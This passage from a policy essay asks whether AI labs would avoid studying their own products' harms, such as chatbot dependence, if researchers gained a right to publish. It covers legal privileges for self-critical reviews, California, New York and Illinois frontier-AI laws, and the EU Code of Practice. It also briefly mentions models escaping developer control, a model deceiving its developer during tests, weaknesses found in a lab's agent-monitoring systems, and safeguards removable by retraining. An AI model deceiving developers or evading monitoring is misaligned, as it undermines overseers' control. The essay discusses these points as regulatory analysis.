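A lab could also continue a study but stop calling it safety research. This would be easy with technical work, because the label is often a matter of choice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as a way to make AI systems do what people want, and later helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A lab could assign a project on why agents ignore instructions to either a safety team or a product team without misrepresenting it.

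Even a publication right based on the content of research rather than its label would become harder to use. Capabilities research, which studies what a model can do, tends to reveal methods that competitors want, so a reviewer would have a defensible reason to remove much of the paper.

But labs also want credit for safety research, which limits how much of it they can relabel. A lab that files its weapons tests under product development will find it harder to show customers and governments that it takes the danger seriously. Labs are probably more tempted to do the opposite and describe ordinary product improvements as safety research. Researchers would also resist relabeling, since many of them chose the job because it was called safety research, and they can leave for a competitor.

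Relabelling is therefore most plausible for technical faults in agents, where it would also do the least damage because the lab would still find and repair the fault. The dependence study involves six months of questions about loneliness, so a lab couldn't present it as an attempt to make the model more capable. A manager who wanted to keep the results private would have to present the study as market research or turn it down.

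## Would protecting self-study from lawsuits encourage more of it?

Much of the harm a lab fears from a dependence study would come from lawsuits. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by letting the researcher publish the study while barring plaintiffs from using it to prove that the lab was careless. American courts and legislatures have tried related ideas since 1970 with hospitals, lenders, factories and airlines, though they usually protected studies by keeping them secret.

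### Safety reviews in a hospital and on a cruise ship

After Frank Bredice died at Doctors Hospital in December 1966, the plaintiff in a malpractice suit asked for the minutes of any staff meetings about his death. The District Court for the District of Columbia refused the request in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970). To keep its accreditation, the hospital had to hold regular meetings where doctors reviewed deaths, complications and wrong diagnoses, on the understanding that their remarks would stay confidential. The judge thought doctors wouldn't criticise each other honestly if a suggestion could become evidence against a colleague. He gave the minutes a qualified privilege, which a plaintiff could overcome only by showing exceptional need. Lawyers now call this the self-critical analysis privilege.

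The judge also predicted that discovery would end the discussions. That seems exaggerated, because a hospital that stopped holding the meetings would have risked its accreditation. The doctors would more likely have kept meeting but said less, like the GM employees who took no notes. The judge had heard one doctor testify, and his opinion cites no hospital where disclosure had made staff less candid.

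The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was much less sympathetic to a cruise company in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992). Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a ship in Hawaii, slipped on deck in 1988 and seriously injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from mooring equipment and asked for a year of minutes from the ship's safety committee. The company produced heavily redacted extracts from four meetings, and a jury found that it had not been negligent. The appeals court ordered a new trial and told the company to hand over the minutes.

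The judges held that the privilege doesn't cover routine safety reviews that a company chooses to do before an accident. They thought companies would continue such reviews without the privilege, to prevent lawsuits and attract workers and customers. They pointed out that car makers advertise safety tests no law requires, and that manufacturers kept testing even after an internal Ford memo on the cost of safety led to very large punitive damages.

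The Ninth Circuit was more willing to protect an investigation done after an accident, when the company already expects a lawsuit, than a review done before any accident. The interviews about cyberattacks support that distinction, since lawyers often discouraged written reports after an attack but companies rarely cut back on security tests beforehand.

A company has an easy decision about a slippery deck, however, because the deck injures its own crew and costs almost nothing to clean. Acting on a study of dependence may require a lab to give up some of its revenue. Car advertisements are also poor evidence that manufacturers investigate every risk, because companies advertise the tests that their cars passed.

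The Supreme Court had raised similar doubts in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, wanted confidential assessments that professors had written about candidates for tenure. The university claimed a privilege to withhold them, arguing that reviewers would otherwise become less candid. The justices called this harm speculative. Some assessments would be disclosed even under the rule the university preferred, so denying the privilege increased the risk of disclosure only a little. The justices also thought some reviewers might respond to that risk by supporting their criticisms with specific examples.

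A publication right should be judged the same way, by how much it changes the chance of disclosure. An author who expects hostile readers may also write a more careful paper. But the professors had to assess the candidate before the university could decide on tenure, while nobody has to run the dependence study.

The Supreme Court also objected that the best evidence of any discrimination by a university was probably in those files. It added that if universities could keep their assessments private, publishers, musicians and law firms would ask for the same treatment.

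Some trial courts still recognise the self-critical analysis privilege. *In re Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018) describes a four-factor test that many of them apply, based partly on criteria listed in the Dowling decision. One of those criteria is that the company expected to keep the document confidential when it wrote it, and did so. A published study can't meet that criterion. The privilege is also too uncertain to encourage much research, because a manager approving a study can't know which court will hear a lawsuit several years later.

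### Lenders that test themselves

In September 1996, Congress passed a law that gave lenders more definite protection. A month earlier, GAO's *Fair Lending* (1996) had suggested reducing the legal risks for lenders that tested themselves for discrimination in good faith. In such a test, a bank might send a Black tester and a white tester with similar finances to ask for the same loan, then compare how its staff treated them.

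The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, sets out the current rule in *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*. The rule covers voluntary tests that a lender designs to check whether it is obeying the law against credit discrimination. Applicants and government agencies can't use the results to prove a violation of that law, but they can use them to set a penalty or remedy once somebody has proved the violation another way or the lender has admitted it.

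The test must also produce information that the lender couldn't have got from its existing records. The privilege covers the testers' reports and the lender's conclusions from them, including drafts. It doesn't cover ordinary loan files or statistical analysis of those files, so a lender can't hide its business records by including them in a study. Outsiders can also find out whether and when the lender ran a test, and what method it used.

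If the results show that the lender probably broke the law, it must correct the problem or lose the privilege. It has to look for the policy that caused the discrimination and assess how far the problem extends. If the test identifies a real applicant whose rights the lender probably violated, the lender must offer that person a remedy.

A lender also loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the results to the public or uses them to defend itself. BankersOnline's *Final Rules From HUD And FRB On Self Testing Privilege* warned in 1997 that a bank could lose its protection by announcing that it had found no discrimination. It complained that the protection was limited and hard to qualify for, and advised banks with good results not to publicize them.

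Few lenders seem to have used the privilege. In 2009 GAO reported that, according to Federal Reserve officials, few lenders tested themselves this way. But testers are expensive to train and react differently to the same questions, and a loan officer who checks a tester's credit score at the first meeting may realise that the application is fake. Many lenders may therefore have thought the tests weren't worth doing even in secret, so we can't conclude from the low numbers that the privilege failed to reassure them.

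The Federal Reserve's rules on lending data give the same impression. They generally prohibited lenders from asking about race or sex on applications for business loans, car loans and credit cards. In 2003 the Federal Reserve kept that ban but allowed lenders to ask for a privileged self-test. According to the Federal Reserve (2008), some people in the industry had said that lenders probably wouldn't collect the information voluntarily without the privilege, but lenders showed little interest in collecting it even with the privilege. Some banks had earlier opposed even a voluntary scheme because they expected examiners to make it compulsory in practice.

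Copying the CFPB rule for AI labs would also conflict with a publication right. Under that rule, a lender loses its privilege if anyone with lawful access to the results voluntarily discloses them. The researcher who ran a lab's study would have lawful access, so she could remove the lab's protection by publishing her paper. The lab would be protected only for studies that stayed private.

### Factories that audit themselves

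By the late 1990s more than 20 states had laws to encourage companies to audit their own compliance with environmental rules. Some laws gave these audits privilege, which kept them from regulators, courts and the public. Others gave companies immunity from fines for violations they found and reported. Many states offered both.

The federal EPA opposed these laws, partly because they reduced the public's access to environmental information. Its own Audit Policy, adopted in 1995, let a company avoid much of the usual penalty if it found a violation, promptly reported it and fixed it. A privilege, by contrast, rewarded companies for looking for violations but let them keep what they found secret.

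The most direct evidence on the state laws is a late-1990s survey of companies by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found that the laws had no effect on whether companies audited themselves or disclosed violations. Companies should be able to report whether they audit, even if they may not know exactly why.

Data on pollution are more favourable. A comparison of industries across states from 1989 to 2003 found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government enforcement activity. Broader immunity raised pollution, presumably because companies had less reason to prevent violations if they could report them afterwards without penalty.

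The survey and the pollution figures are hard to reconcile. The pollution study attributes its result to protection encouraging audits, but it measured emissions and inspections, not audits. If the survey was right and companies audited no more than before, something else must have reduced the pollution. States that passed such laws may also have differed from other states in ways the comparison did not account for.

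In 2005, Sarah Stafford compared how well companies followed hazardous waste rules before and after the federal policy began, and found no significant evidence that it had improved compliance overall. The EPA listed a 26% increase in the number of companies reporting violations among its achievements for 2002, but Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor. The policy can reward a company for reporting a paperwork error even if the company does nothing about its worst problems.

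Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that factories were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Immunity from prosecution also made reporting more likely. In a 2011 study, they found that factories that reported violations and promised to police themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But companies that volunteer to report may be the ones that already intended to improve.

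These studies suggest that limited protection works better when a company also fears that an inspector will find the problem first. Hardly anyone could check whether a chatbot makes its users dependent without the lab's data, so legal protection alone would probably have less effect. Environmental audits also have a clearer purpose, because they compare a factory with a legal standard and show the company what it has to fix. No law sets a similar standard for how much loneliness a chatbot may cause.

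### Pilots who report mistakes

Aviation is the usual example of how protection helps reveal problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

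In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such incidents. NASA was a better choice than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, because it couldn't punish anyone. NASA removes the names from the reports. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend pilots for an unintentional violation they report within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports.

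Airlines later set up their own programmes, in which a small group from the company, the union and the FAA reviews pilots' reports. In 2008 programmes at several large airlines, including American and Delta, lapsed after pilots' unions and management disagreed about protection from discipline. The unions thought this protection mattered. Still, nobody can tell how many reports NASA would have received without protection, or how much of the improvement in air safety came from the reports rather than from better equipment and training.

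Aviation's protections for pilots who report mistakes encourage individuals to speak up, but getting a company to investigate itself is a different problem. The pilot is usually confessing something, and the protection is for her. A researcher who studies dependence has done nothing wrong, but her employer may have to pay, and it can prevent the study from starting.

Courts have protected the airlines less reliably. In 1997 a federal court gave a qualified privilege to reports from American Airlines' programme in a case about a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 another court refused to protect Comair's reports in a case about a crash in Lexington, Kentucky. Airlines still run these programmes, so the risk that a court will demand the reports evidently hasn't stopped them.

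Crash investigations provide a better model for published research. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, publishes reports on the probable cause of crashes, and US law bars anyone from using those reports in a lawsuit for damages. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual findings and ask their own experts what caused the crash. The public gets the full analysis, and a jury has to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. But the board investigates whether the airline wants it to or not, so its work can't show whether such a rule makes companies more willing to study themselves.

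### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposal on cyberattack response. They want a new privilege for everything a company writes while responding to an attack, including messages among its technical staff. The attack would trigger the privilege, so the company wouldn't need to put a lawyer in charge. The company also wouldn't lose the privilege by sharing a report with an insurer, regulator or business partner.

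The proposal would also add a rule of evidence modelled on Federal Rule 407, under which a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Without that rule, a company might delay fixing a staircase because the new handrail would look like an admission. After a cyberattack, the new rule would cover changes the company made, while the privilege would cover the investigators' report and any advice the company ignored.

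In return, companies would have to reveal more facts. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy companies and hospitals, to report certain attacks to the government and describe the weaknesses the hackers exploited and the defences in place. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest extending this duty to all severe attacks. They recognise that the company would still choose what to collect, and that nobody could later recover data it failed to save. A more ambitious version would preserve server logs and copies of files through a separate process and give them to plaintiffs. The company's investigators could then write candidly, because their report would no longer be the main evidence of what happened.

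The proposal excludes tests that companies run before an attack, since companies rarely skip those anyway. According to the article, a broader privilege could lead companies to involve outside consultants in routine work, such as keeping computer logs, just to hide the results.

The Sedona Conference, a group of judges and lawyers, proposed a broader privilege that would cover some of this earlier work. Lawyers at Pepper Hamilton criticised the proposal in Law360's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info* (2019). They expected companies to claim that nearly all their security checks were responses to a threat, and they expected courts to disagree about how immediate a threat had to be.

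This is a problem for extending the idea to AI research. Most research on AI risk happens before anyone has proved a harm in court, when both the Ninth Circuit and Schwarcz's team think companies need protection least. The best reply is that their reasoning depends on the company having its own motive to investigate, and that motive is much weaker for the dependence study.

### A study that plaintiffs can read but not use

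Under such a rule, the researcher could publish the dependence study, but plaintiffs could not show it to a jury as proof that the lab was careless. The rule would also have to cover drafts and colleagues' comments. Plaintiffs could still demand usage records, complaints and messages about the product, and hire experts to analyse them.

The survey answers are the hardest case. They are facts, but they exist only because the lab ran the study. If plaintiffs can obtain them, an expert can repeat the researcher's analysis and present the same result to the jury, so the lab gains little from the protection. If plaintiffs can't obtain them, they may be able to show how many hours people spent with the chatbot but not whether those people saw less of their friends. The lending rule protects new information of this kind, while a rule that keeps all the underlying facts available would let plaintiffs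 obtain it.

Protection from lawsuits helps more when lawsuits cause more of the damage from a bad result. In the earlier example, a 60% chance of bad news coming out reduced a study's value from 0.045 to 0.024, below its cost of 0.03. Suppose the new rule prevents all losses from lawsuits. If lawsuits account for half of the loss from a published bad result, the study is then worth 0.0345, and the company runs it. If they account for only a fifth, the study is worth about 0.028, and the company still drops it. The rule has to remove about 29% of the loss to change the decision.

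Legal protection can make a bigger difference to a manager who expects bad news. In the example, a manager who sees an 80% chance of a bad result, and can fix the product, values the study at 0.010 if bad news always comes out. Halving the loss from bad news coming out raises that to 0.038, which is enough for the manager to approve the study. If the same manager can't or won't fix the product, the study is worth only 0.018 even if the result stays secret, which is too little for approval. Legal protection can't get a company to run a study it wouldn't want even in private, which may be why so few lenders tested themselves.

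The lab would still face bad press, possibly new regulation, and any lawsuits that the paper prompted, which limits how much a rule of evidence can achieve. (Under strict liability the rule would matter less to begin with.)

### What injured people would lose

Suppose early results, two months into the dependence study, show that heavy users are withdrawing from their friends. The lab publishes the final paper ten months later. During those ten months, a man becomes dependent on the chatbot. He later sues, and he wants to prove that the lab knew about the danger and failed to warn him. The early results are his best evidence, and the rule would keep them from the jury.

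The Dowling decision raised this problem. Internal reviews can show whether a company considered a hazard dangerous, whom it told to fix the hazard and how quickly they acted. The judges thought that a privilege for product safety reviews would make it almost impossible for some plaintiffs to prove malice, which they may need to do to win punitive damages. It would also obstruct claims that a manufacturer had fraudulently hidden a danger, such as those against tobacco companies.

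Publication solves part of this problem, because a lab can't easily hide a danger that its own researcher has described in a journal. Lawmakers could therefore protect only studies that a lab lets its researchers publish promptly and in full. They could also let plaintiffs use any study to prove that the lab lied. Under those terms, Meta would have had no protection for research it kept private while calling its platforms safe.

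But the man who was harmed before publication would still lose his evidence. A lab might also publish a damaging study, change nothing and rely on the rule to keep the study out of court. If ignoring a warning no longer hurts labs in court, they could do more research but fix fewer problems.

The lending privilege deals with this by requiring lenders to correct what they find. That condition would be harder to apply to chatbots. A bank can offer a loan to someone it wrongly rejected, but people could argue for years about whether a reminder to take breaks is an adequate response to dependence. A time limit might be easier to enforce. Plaintiffs could not use the study to criticise what the lab did until it had had the results for a reasonable period, but they could use it to show what the lab ignored after that. This would help the man in the example only if the period was short.

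A lab might also try to protect ordinary records by adding a few survey questions and calling the project a study. The lending rule guards against this by excluding existing records and any analysis of them. But much of the most useful research on chatbots analyses existing conversations. Excluding that work would leave it exposed to lawsuits, while protecting it would let labs keep their most revealing analyses out of court.

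### Bills that would protect AI developers

Two American bills from 2025 offered AI developers protection from liability in exchange for greater openness or outside checks. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the system's design, testing and limitations, and update it after discovering a significant failure. The original version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their system.

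Both bills go further than a rule about evidence, because they could defeat a claim even if the injured person had plenty of other proof. The environmental laws suggest that such broad protection could backfire, since pollution fell with limited immunity but rose when the immunity was more sweeping. The duty to report newly discovered failures has the same weakness as the old rule for chemical manufacturers, because a developer that never discovers a failure has nothing to report.

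The RISE Act would also do little for the dependence study. Its protection applies only when a professional stands between the AI system and the person it harms, and most people who become attached to a chatbot use it on their own.

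## Can AI labs be required to investigate and keep records?

Legal protection could make a dependence study less risky for a lab, but the lab could still decide not to run it. Lawmakers could instead require the research, as they do with drug approval trials, so that a lab couldn't avoid a bad result by cancelling the study.

Three American states and the European Union have written rules of this kind for the most advanced AI models. These rules mostly cover catastrophes, and a lab that never studies dependence probably doesn't break any of them.

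### California

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

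These companies must have a process for assessing catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the term covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover gradual harms, such as a chatbot making a million people lonelier over several years.

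The law requires each company to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, and to follow it, but doesn't list any tests. The company chooses the methods and thresholds, and can change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A particular test is therefore compulsory only while the company commits to it in its framework.

Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The company must report a critical safety incident, such as a death caused by losing control of a model,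 within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The company may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, as well as material whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law. It can't remove a result just because the result looks bad. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law imposes no general duty to keep raw test results or researchers' notes.

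The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company covered takes in more than that in a day.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk, grounds for redaction and five-year retention period as California's law. It is stricter in a few places. A company must describe its methods "in detail", report incidents within 72 hours, and get the state's agreement before changing the schedule for its summaries on internal use. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can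 also add reporting requirements, so New York could later require more detail about tests without passing another law.

Illinois will require annual independent audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires independent audits (Cooley, 2026).

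Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same risks as California's law and has the same rules on redaction. From 2028 a company must publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether it has followed the framework and met its duties to publish. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

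The audit should make it harder for the company to hide a bad result behind a vague summary, because the auditor can compare the summary with the test data. It could also reveal that the company never ran a test it had promised. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework contains good tests. The company may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents.

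Employers in New York City could avoid a bias audit by deciding their software wasn't covered. A large AI lab will find that harder in Illinois, because coverage depends on revenue and computing power, and the state will publish a list of registered companies. Outsiders will notice if a leading lab posts no audit. The bill the Illinois General Assembly considered also set the same maximum penalties as New York's law and applied them to missing audits.

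### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can comply by following the Code of Practice or by another method they choose.

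The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers more risks than the American laws. Companies that sign it must always assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must also identify other systemic risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights.

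For each risk, the company has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, search existing research and incident records, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. It must carry out a full assessment before release and lighter tests at chosen points during development. The chapter doesn't prescribe particular tests, but it generally calls for methods that are at least state of the art. Independent outsiders must usually test the model too. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists exceptions for when the model is similar to one already known to be safe and for when the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

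Signatories to the EU's AI code of practice must document their evaluations and results, and keep these records for at least ten years after release. They must also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and a report on each model before release, and report some serious incidents within two or five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The public may see much less, because a company has to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

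### Required and discretionary research

The table applies these rules to six research questions. "Required" means that a covered company must assess the risk in some way, though it need not run a thorough study. The middle column applies to California now and will apply to New York and Illinois once those states' requirements take effect.

| Research question | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
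| Could the model help someone build a biological weapon? | Required | Required |
| Could it escape its developer's control? | Required | Required |
| Could it help a person carry out a cyberattack? | Discretionary, unless the model acts without meaningful oversight | Required |
| Could it manipulate large numbers of people? | Discretionary | Required |
| Do heavy users become dependent and see less of their friends? | Discretionary | Arguable |
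| Which jobs could it replace? | Discretionary | Probably discretionary |

The EU could argue that widespread dependence is a risk to public health. But the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chapter's drafters stress that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is mainly about dangers specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A lab could reply that older and weaker chatbots make people dependent too. Even if it lost that argument, it might meet its duty by reviewing published studies and tracking complaints. The Code does not clearly require it to follow several thousand users for six months.

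The state laws therefore require the research that labs already had good reasons to do, and leave out the subjects that labs would be most tempted to stop studying. The EU Code does better, mainly because it includes manipulation.

### Easy tests

Suppose a lab promises in its framework to "evaluate biological risk before release". It could keep that promise by recruiting 150 people with no scientific training and measuring whether the model helps them with laboratory work, which might take months. It could also keep it by putting 200 questions to the model in an afternoon and reporting that the model refused to answer the dangerous ones.

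The afternoon's test is weak because people can often get round a model's refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed safety reports published before SB 53 and found that labs rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards on, although customers could easily remove them by retraining the model. Meta published one sentence about its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with weapons, reporting no meaningful effect. OpenAI's report on o1 was far more detailed, so the other labs could presumably have published more.

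The penalty for breaking a framework also gives labs a reason to promise very little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's framework as promising outside evaluations "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise them "as appropriate". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a lab had broken such a promise. OpenAI's wording dates from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so fear of the penalty can't fully explain the vagueness. The scarcity of qualified evaluators may be another reason for it.

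Breaking a precise promise may not cost a lab much either. If California's attorney general has a one in five chance of learning that a lab skipped a test, the expected fine is at most $200,000, which could easily be less than the cost of the test. But the lab's own staff might report it. The people who would have run the test would know it was skipped, and SB 53 protects employees who work on the gravest risks if they tell the attorney general that the lab has broken the law. This protection doesn't cover publishing, and it would rarely help someone who studies dependence.

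### Risks that nobody has found

The EU Code makes companies search for risks that its drafters didn't think of, using incident reports, near misses and published research. This works once somebody has found evidence of a risk. For example, other labs should consider OpenAI's study of loneliness with the MIT Media Lab when they list the risks of their own models. A publication right could lead to more required research in the same way, because one lab's awkward paper would make it harder for other labs to leave the subject off their lists. But somebody has to choose to run the first study, before the research is required.

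Incident reporting has a similar weakness, because the state laws require a report only once a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. A lab that monitors its systems badly will therefore have less to report. US chemical manufacturers were in much the same position. The state laws require each lab to describe how it identifies incidents, but a lab can miss problems even when it is looking for them. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 an outside evaluator working inside Anthropic found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents.

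The state laws include an exception that avoids discouraging research. Labs must normally report an incident if a model deceives its developer in a way that seriously increases the risk of a catastrophe, but not if this happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Without the exception, every test that found deception could require an incident report, which would give labs a reason to test less. The lab may still have to include the result in the summary it publishes when it releases the model.

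### Records that don't exist

New York's original law would have required companies to keep testing records while a model was in use and for five years afterward, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. An amendment removed that duty before the law took effect. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, the final text was weaker than the bill the legislature passed.

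The original rule would have preserved bad results that somebody had written down, but not those the team only discussed. The EU Code goes a little further. Signatories must set up ways of recording information relevant to incidents in advance, because it may otherwise be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of one. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. If a lab considers dependence and decides that it isn't a systemic risk, the AI Office should be able to ask why, though no rule can produce a record of a study that nobody proposed.

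### Penalties for false statements

All three state laws forbid companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. One objection to SB 53 is that this rule will lead companies to say less. An executive who discusses the dangers of a new model on a podcast might say something that a prosecutor later calls misleading, and could avoid that legal risk by not discussing them.

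Supporters of the law reply that it also compels companies to speak about catastrophic risk. A lab must publish its framework and a summary of its assessments for each new model, and the maximum fine is the same for failing to publish as for lying. But the duty to publish doesn't cover podcasts and blog posts, so a cautious company may still say less there.

Both sides have a point, and the effect depends on how much detail the compulsory reports contain. If California accepts a few bland sentences, the public could lose candid remarks and gain little. If it requires real results, the ban on false statements helps readers trust them. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That should protect honest mistakes, although a company's lawyers may still prefer vague wording that is hard to prove false.

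The exemption could also affect what a lab chooses to learn. A lab can't easily claim it called its model safe in good faith if its own tests suggested otherwise. It has a better claim if it never ran the tests, though a court might find it unreasonable to call an untested model safe. A publication right would strengthen the incentive not to test, because a researcher's paper could show that the lab knew its statement was false. This matters most for tests the lab hasn't promised in its framework, since skipping a promised test is itself a violation.

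### The avoidance that remains

A large lab can no longer lawfully ignore the catastrophic risks named in these rules, at least in California and the EU. It also gains less by giving a weapons test to a contractor or putting a lawyer in charge, because the company itself must still publish a summary. But it can still choose an easy test and record little beyond what the summary requires.

An American lab can still refuse to study dependence, leave the study unrecorded, or move it elsewhere without breaking any of the state laws described here. The new duties could make such studies less likely if labs pay for the required tests by cutting discretionary research, though there is no evidence yet that this has happened.

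Lawmakers could close this gap, because dependence is no longer an unknown risk. They could require any company with more than, say, 10 million chatbot users to survey a random sample of them about dependence every year, and to register its method beforehand. If the law also set a minimum sample size and survey length, a lab couldn't comply by running a token survey. But the lab could still ignore the next unknown harm until somebody else noticed it.

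## Which terms of a publication right would reduce avoidance?

Research on harms not yet named in any law will stay voluntary. Whether a publication right would discourage that research depends partly on the right's terms, such as who holds it, when it begins and what a lab can delay or remove.

The earlier numerical example can be used to compare them. Suppose a bad result from the dependence study has a 10% chance of leaking, and researchers with a right to publish would release half of the bad results that would otherwise stay private. The right then raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 55%. The study's value to the lab falls from about 0.042 to 0.026, and because it costs 0.03, the lab drops it. (This assumes that the lab gains nothing by fixing the chatbot, since people who depend on it less will probably also use it less.)

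Some terms, such as protecting researchers from retaliation or limiting what a lab can redact, make a bad result more likely to become public. On their own, they give the lab more reason to avoid the study. Other terms reduce the damage from a bad result that comes out, and in this example cutting that damage by about 22% would be enough for the lab to go ahead with the study. A public register could make refusing a study embarrassing. AI labs have tried few of these terms, so most of what follows about their effects is inferred from the model and from other industries.

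### Who holds the right

If the publication right covers only a lab's own researchers, the lab can hire a contractor to do the study. Suppose that raises the cost by 0.005, to 0.035. The result still has only a 10% chance of leaking, so the study is worth 0.042 to the lab, which goes ahead with it. The lab learns whether its chatbot makes people dependent, but the public probably doesn't find out.

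If lawmakers also gave contractors the right, the lab in the example would have no private way to run the study and would cancel it. Covering contractors helps only if other terms have already made the lab willing to do the study openly.

Contractors would also need access to the data, since a lab could divide a study so that none of them saw all of it. The right could require that at least one person who holds it has access to the complete results. It would also have to cover studies that a lab's lawyers commission, though their legal advice about those studies could stay private.

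### When the right begins

A right that covers only finished studies gives labs a reason to stop studies early. Suppose the first two months of the dependence study cost 0.01 and already reveal the answer. The lab could start every such study, stop if the result is bad, and spend the other 0.02 only if it is good. Leaving leaks aside, the public would see only the good results, and the lab would gain 0.025 on average after costs, compared with 0.015 if it finished every study and hid the bad results.

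The right therefore has to cover partial data. Early results are often wrong, as the cyberattack investigators found, so a reasonable compromise would let the researcher publish them only if the lab stops the study before its planned end. She could then explain how much data was missing.

The lab and the researcher could agree on these terms when the lab approves the study, before either knows the result, much as Meta gave up its veto over the 2020 election studies in advance. But agreeing early doesn't help if the manager refuses to approve the study.

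### Time to repair the product

Software security has a well-established compromise between secrecy and immediate publication, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company gets a fixed period to repair the flaw, and then the finder publishes the details whether or not the repair is finished.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software, generally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. If the company releases a repair in that time, the team usually waits another 30 days so people can install it. The deadline is much shorter if attackers are already using the flaw. In 2022, Project Zero said that companies had taken an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Most companies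 can clearly meet this kind of time limit, though things other than the deadline may have made them faster.

The fixed date matters because a company that could keep asking for more time could in practice veto publication. University publication policies limit sponsors' delays for the same reason.

A similar delay would let a lab announce its repair along with the bad result. Announcing a problem the lab has fixed does less damage than a leaked study that the lab ignored. If the delay reduced the damage by 30%, the study in the example would be worth about 0.032, so the lab would run it. Nobody has measured how much a delay would reduce the damage for an AI lab.

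The comparison with software has two weaknesses. First, outsiders can usually look for a software flaw without the company's permission, so the deadline affects how fast the company repairs it but has little effect on whether anyone looks. The dependence study needs the lab's approval and data. Second, delaying publication of a software flaw protects users from attackers, whereas delaying the dependence study would leave users unwarned. The lab could address this by telling heavy users about the risk immediately and publishing the full study later.

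### A register of refused studies

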